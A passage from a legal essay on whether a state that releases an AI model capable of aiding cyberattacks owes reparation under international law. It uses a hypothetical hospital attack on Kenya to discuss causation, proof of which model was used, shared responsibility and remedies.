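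*Causation in the Law of State Responsibility*, an article in the British Yearbook of International Law, argues that the legal test for whether an injury is too remote should be whether it was foreseeable, not whether it was direct. This would help Kenya, since an attack on a hospital is an obvious danger of publishing a model that is good at hacking. But the test does not settle what should happen when another model would have led to the same damage, because Northland could have foreseen both the attack and the substitute.

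### The gang's own decision

Northland might add that the gang's free choice to attack broke the causal link between the release and the damage. A later act sometimes has this effect. If somebody used a published recipe model to write a threatening letter, few people would blame the letter on a failure to test the model's recipes.

The objection is weak when the broken duty exists to protect people from that kind of choice. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* (2026) notes that the International Law Commission's 2001 commentary includes, among the factors relevant to causation, whether the harm fell within the purpose of the rule. A duty to test a model for help with cyberattacks exists only to prevent misuse, so Northland could hardly treat misuse as an unrelated event.

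The case law is broadly consistent with this. Albania was responsible for the damage in the Corfu Channel although unknown people had laid the mines. In its 2022 judgment, the ICJ cited that case as an example of one state owing full reparation for harm with more than one cause. The court also held Uganda responsible for what independent groups did in Ituri.

Uganda had no such duty of vigilance outside Ituri, and the Court refused reparation for the acts of rebels there that Uganda neither controlled nor supported. For groups that Uganda had trained or supported, the Court asked in each case whether the support was a sufficiently direct and certain cause of the damage. Publishing weights for everyone is less direct help than training a militia. Northland's better argument would be that many other causes came between its release and this attack, including the gang's own skill and the hospitals'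 neglected updates. That could reduce Northland's share without making the release irrelevant.

### Proving which model the gang used

So far, we have assumed that everyone knows the gang used Northland's model. In practice, Kenya might never find out, because a gang that runs a downloaded copy controls the records of its use and can delete them.

Even identifying the attacker can be difficult. After hackers attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the FBI linked the attack's code and infrastructure to earlier operations it attributed to North Korea, but experts disputed the attribution, as Walton describes in *Duties Owed*. A claimant who identified the attacker would still have to identify the model the attacker used.

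The best evidence would be a seized computer containing the weights and the gang's conversations with the model. Without one, investigators could give each model the same task and see which produced code like that used in the attack. This would be circumstantial evidence at most, particularly if the gang had modified its copy of the model or rewritten the output. Two models trained on similar data might also produce similar code.

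Kenya could lose because it could not prove which model the gang used, even if both states had been careless and the gang had certainly used one of their models. In comparable cases, where claimants generally cannot prove causation, some domestic courts presume it or impose liability in proportion to its probability (Puppe and Wright, 2016). Krupa-Lipińska (2016), in *The Problem of the Indeterminate Defendant*, compares European solutions and prefers proportional liability when nobody knows which of several defendants caused the harm. Under proportional liability, if the evidence gave a 70% chance that the gang used Northland's model and a 30% chance that it used Southland's, Northland would pay $63 million and Southland $27 million.

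This would be a sensible compromise, but it comes from domestic law. The rejection of Congo's 45% claim does not rule it out, because that percentage measured influence over territory, not the probability of having caused an injury. Still, according to the United Nations text of the climate opinion, causation cannot be presumed. In exceptional cases, the ICJ can award an approximate overall sum when the extent of the damage is uncertain. That would help Kenya prove how much it lost, but not which state was responsible.

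### When both states contributed

The gang might also have used Southland's model to find a flaw in the hospitals' software and Northland's to build the attack. If both governments had failed to take due care, both releases would have contributed to a single loss that Kenya could not sensibly divide between them.

Article 47 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. The injured state may hold each of them responsible, but cannot recover more than its total loss. The article would apply if Northland and Southland had jointly run the laboratory that published a model. Two governments that separately approved different models have committed two wrongful acts, and according to the Commission's commentary, each state's responsibility depends on its own conduct and obligations.

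The commentary is less clear about who pays when separate acts cause one injury. In 2022 the ICJ accepted that in some situations a single state must make full reparation, while in others the court should divide the damage among those responsible. The Court had in mind the Congolese city of Kisangani, where Ugandan and Rwandan troops had fought each other, but it gave no general rule for deciding which approach applies.

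The *Guiding Principles* favour full reparation. Under Principle 10, every state that shares responsibility for an indivisible injury owes the whole amount, unless its contribution was negligible. Kenya could collect $90 million from Northland, and Principle 12 would let Northland recover a share from Southland. Under a divided award, Kenya might have to pursue both states and would bear the loss if one refused to pay. Full reparation is better for victims, though a state that made a small mistake might object to paying a much more careless state's share first.

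States share responsibility only if each has breached an obligation. If Southland had tested its model properly and reasonably allowed its release, it would owe Kenya nothing on this basis, even if the gang had used its model. So Northland could not recover any of the compensation from Southland, and a court would have to decide whether Northland should bear the whole loss or only part of it.

### What remains without compensation

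If Kenya cannot prove causation, it can still seek a declaration that Northland broke its duty. The declaration would establish publicly that Northland had to test its models, though it would not pay for new hospital computers. Other governments could cite the ruling when Northland next considered a release. The United Nations text also mentions apologies and public acknowledgement as possible forms of satisfaction.

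Getting a case before the ICJ may be harder than winning a declaration. The Court can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Neither China nor the United States has a general acceptance in force, so a claimant against either would need a treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction over the particular dispute.

A responsible state must also end a continuing wrongful act. Ending the act cannot undo the release of a model's weights, but the breach may include more than the upload. If Northland still has no system for testing models, that failure continues with every new release. The ICJ said that cessation may require a state to revoke the laws or administrative measures that constitute the wrongful act. Those measures could include a standing permission to publish untested models.

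The original obligation also continues after the breach. Northland would still have to do whatever could reduce the danger, such as telling other governments what the model can do and helping software firms fix the flaws it exploits.

Assurances about later releases might be the most valuable remedy. Northland could promise to require tests before publication and to notify foreign governments, and a court could ask for guarantees that it would keep the promise. The ICJ declined to order such guarantees from Serbia in 2007 because it found Bosnia's reasons for fearing a repetition insufficient. Kenya would have better reasons if Northland's developers published a new model every few months and the Northland government had changed nothing since the attack.

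A country the gang had not harmed would have a less certain right to make these demands. In the climate opinion, the ICJ held that all states have an interest in protecting global commons such as the atmosphere, so any state may seek an end to a breach and assurances that it will not be repeated, though not reparation for itself. Kenya's hospitals are not a global commons. Other countries would have a better argument if a model could help start a worldwide epidemic, but the Court has not extended the principle that far.

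The rules on compensation may become clearer. The International Law Commission's *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* (2025) records its decision to study the subject and appoint Mārtiņš Paparinskis as special rapporteur. Paparinskis has proposed a safeguard against crippling awards, which Oyarzábal supports. Such a limit could matter greatly if a model helped cause an epidemic, since the damage might exceed what the responsible state could pay.

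A pooled fund could compensate victims without determining which model an attacker had used. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, examines vaccine injury programmes and nuclear liability conventions as possible templates for addressing cross-border AI harm. Tran does not propose a specific design, and expects rivalry between states to make agreement difficult. If governments financed the fund, they would also have to justify using public money to insure companies against the risks of their own products. If developers financed it, the fund could charge more for models released without proper tests, so that careful developers did not subsidise careless ones.
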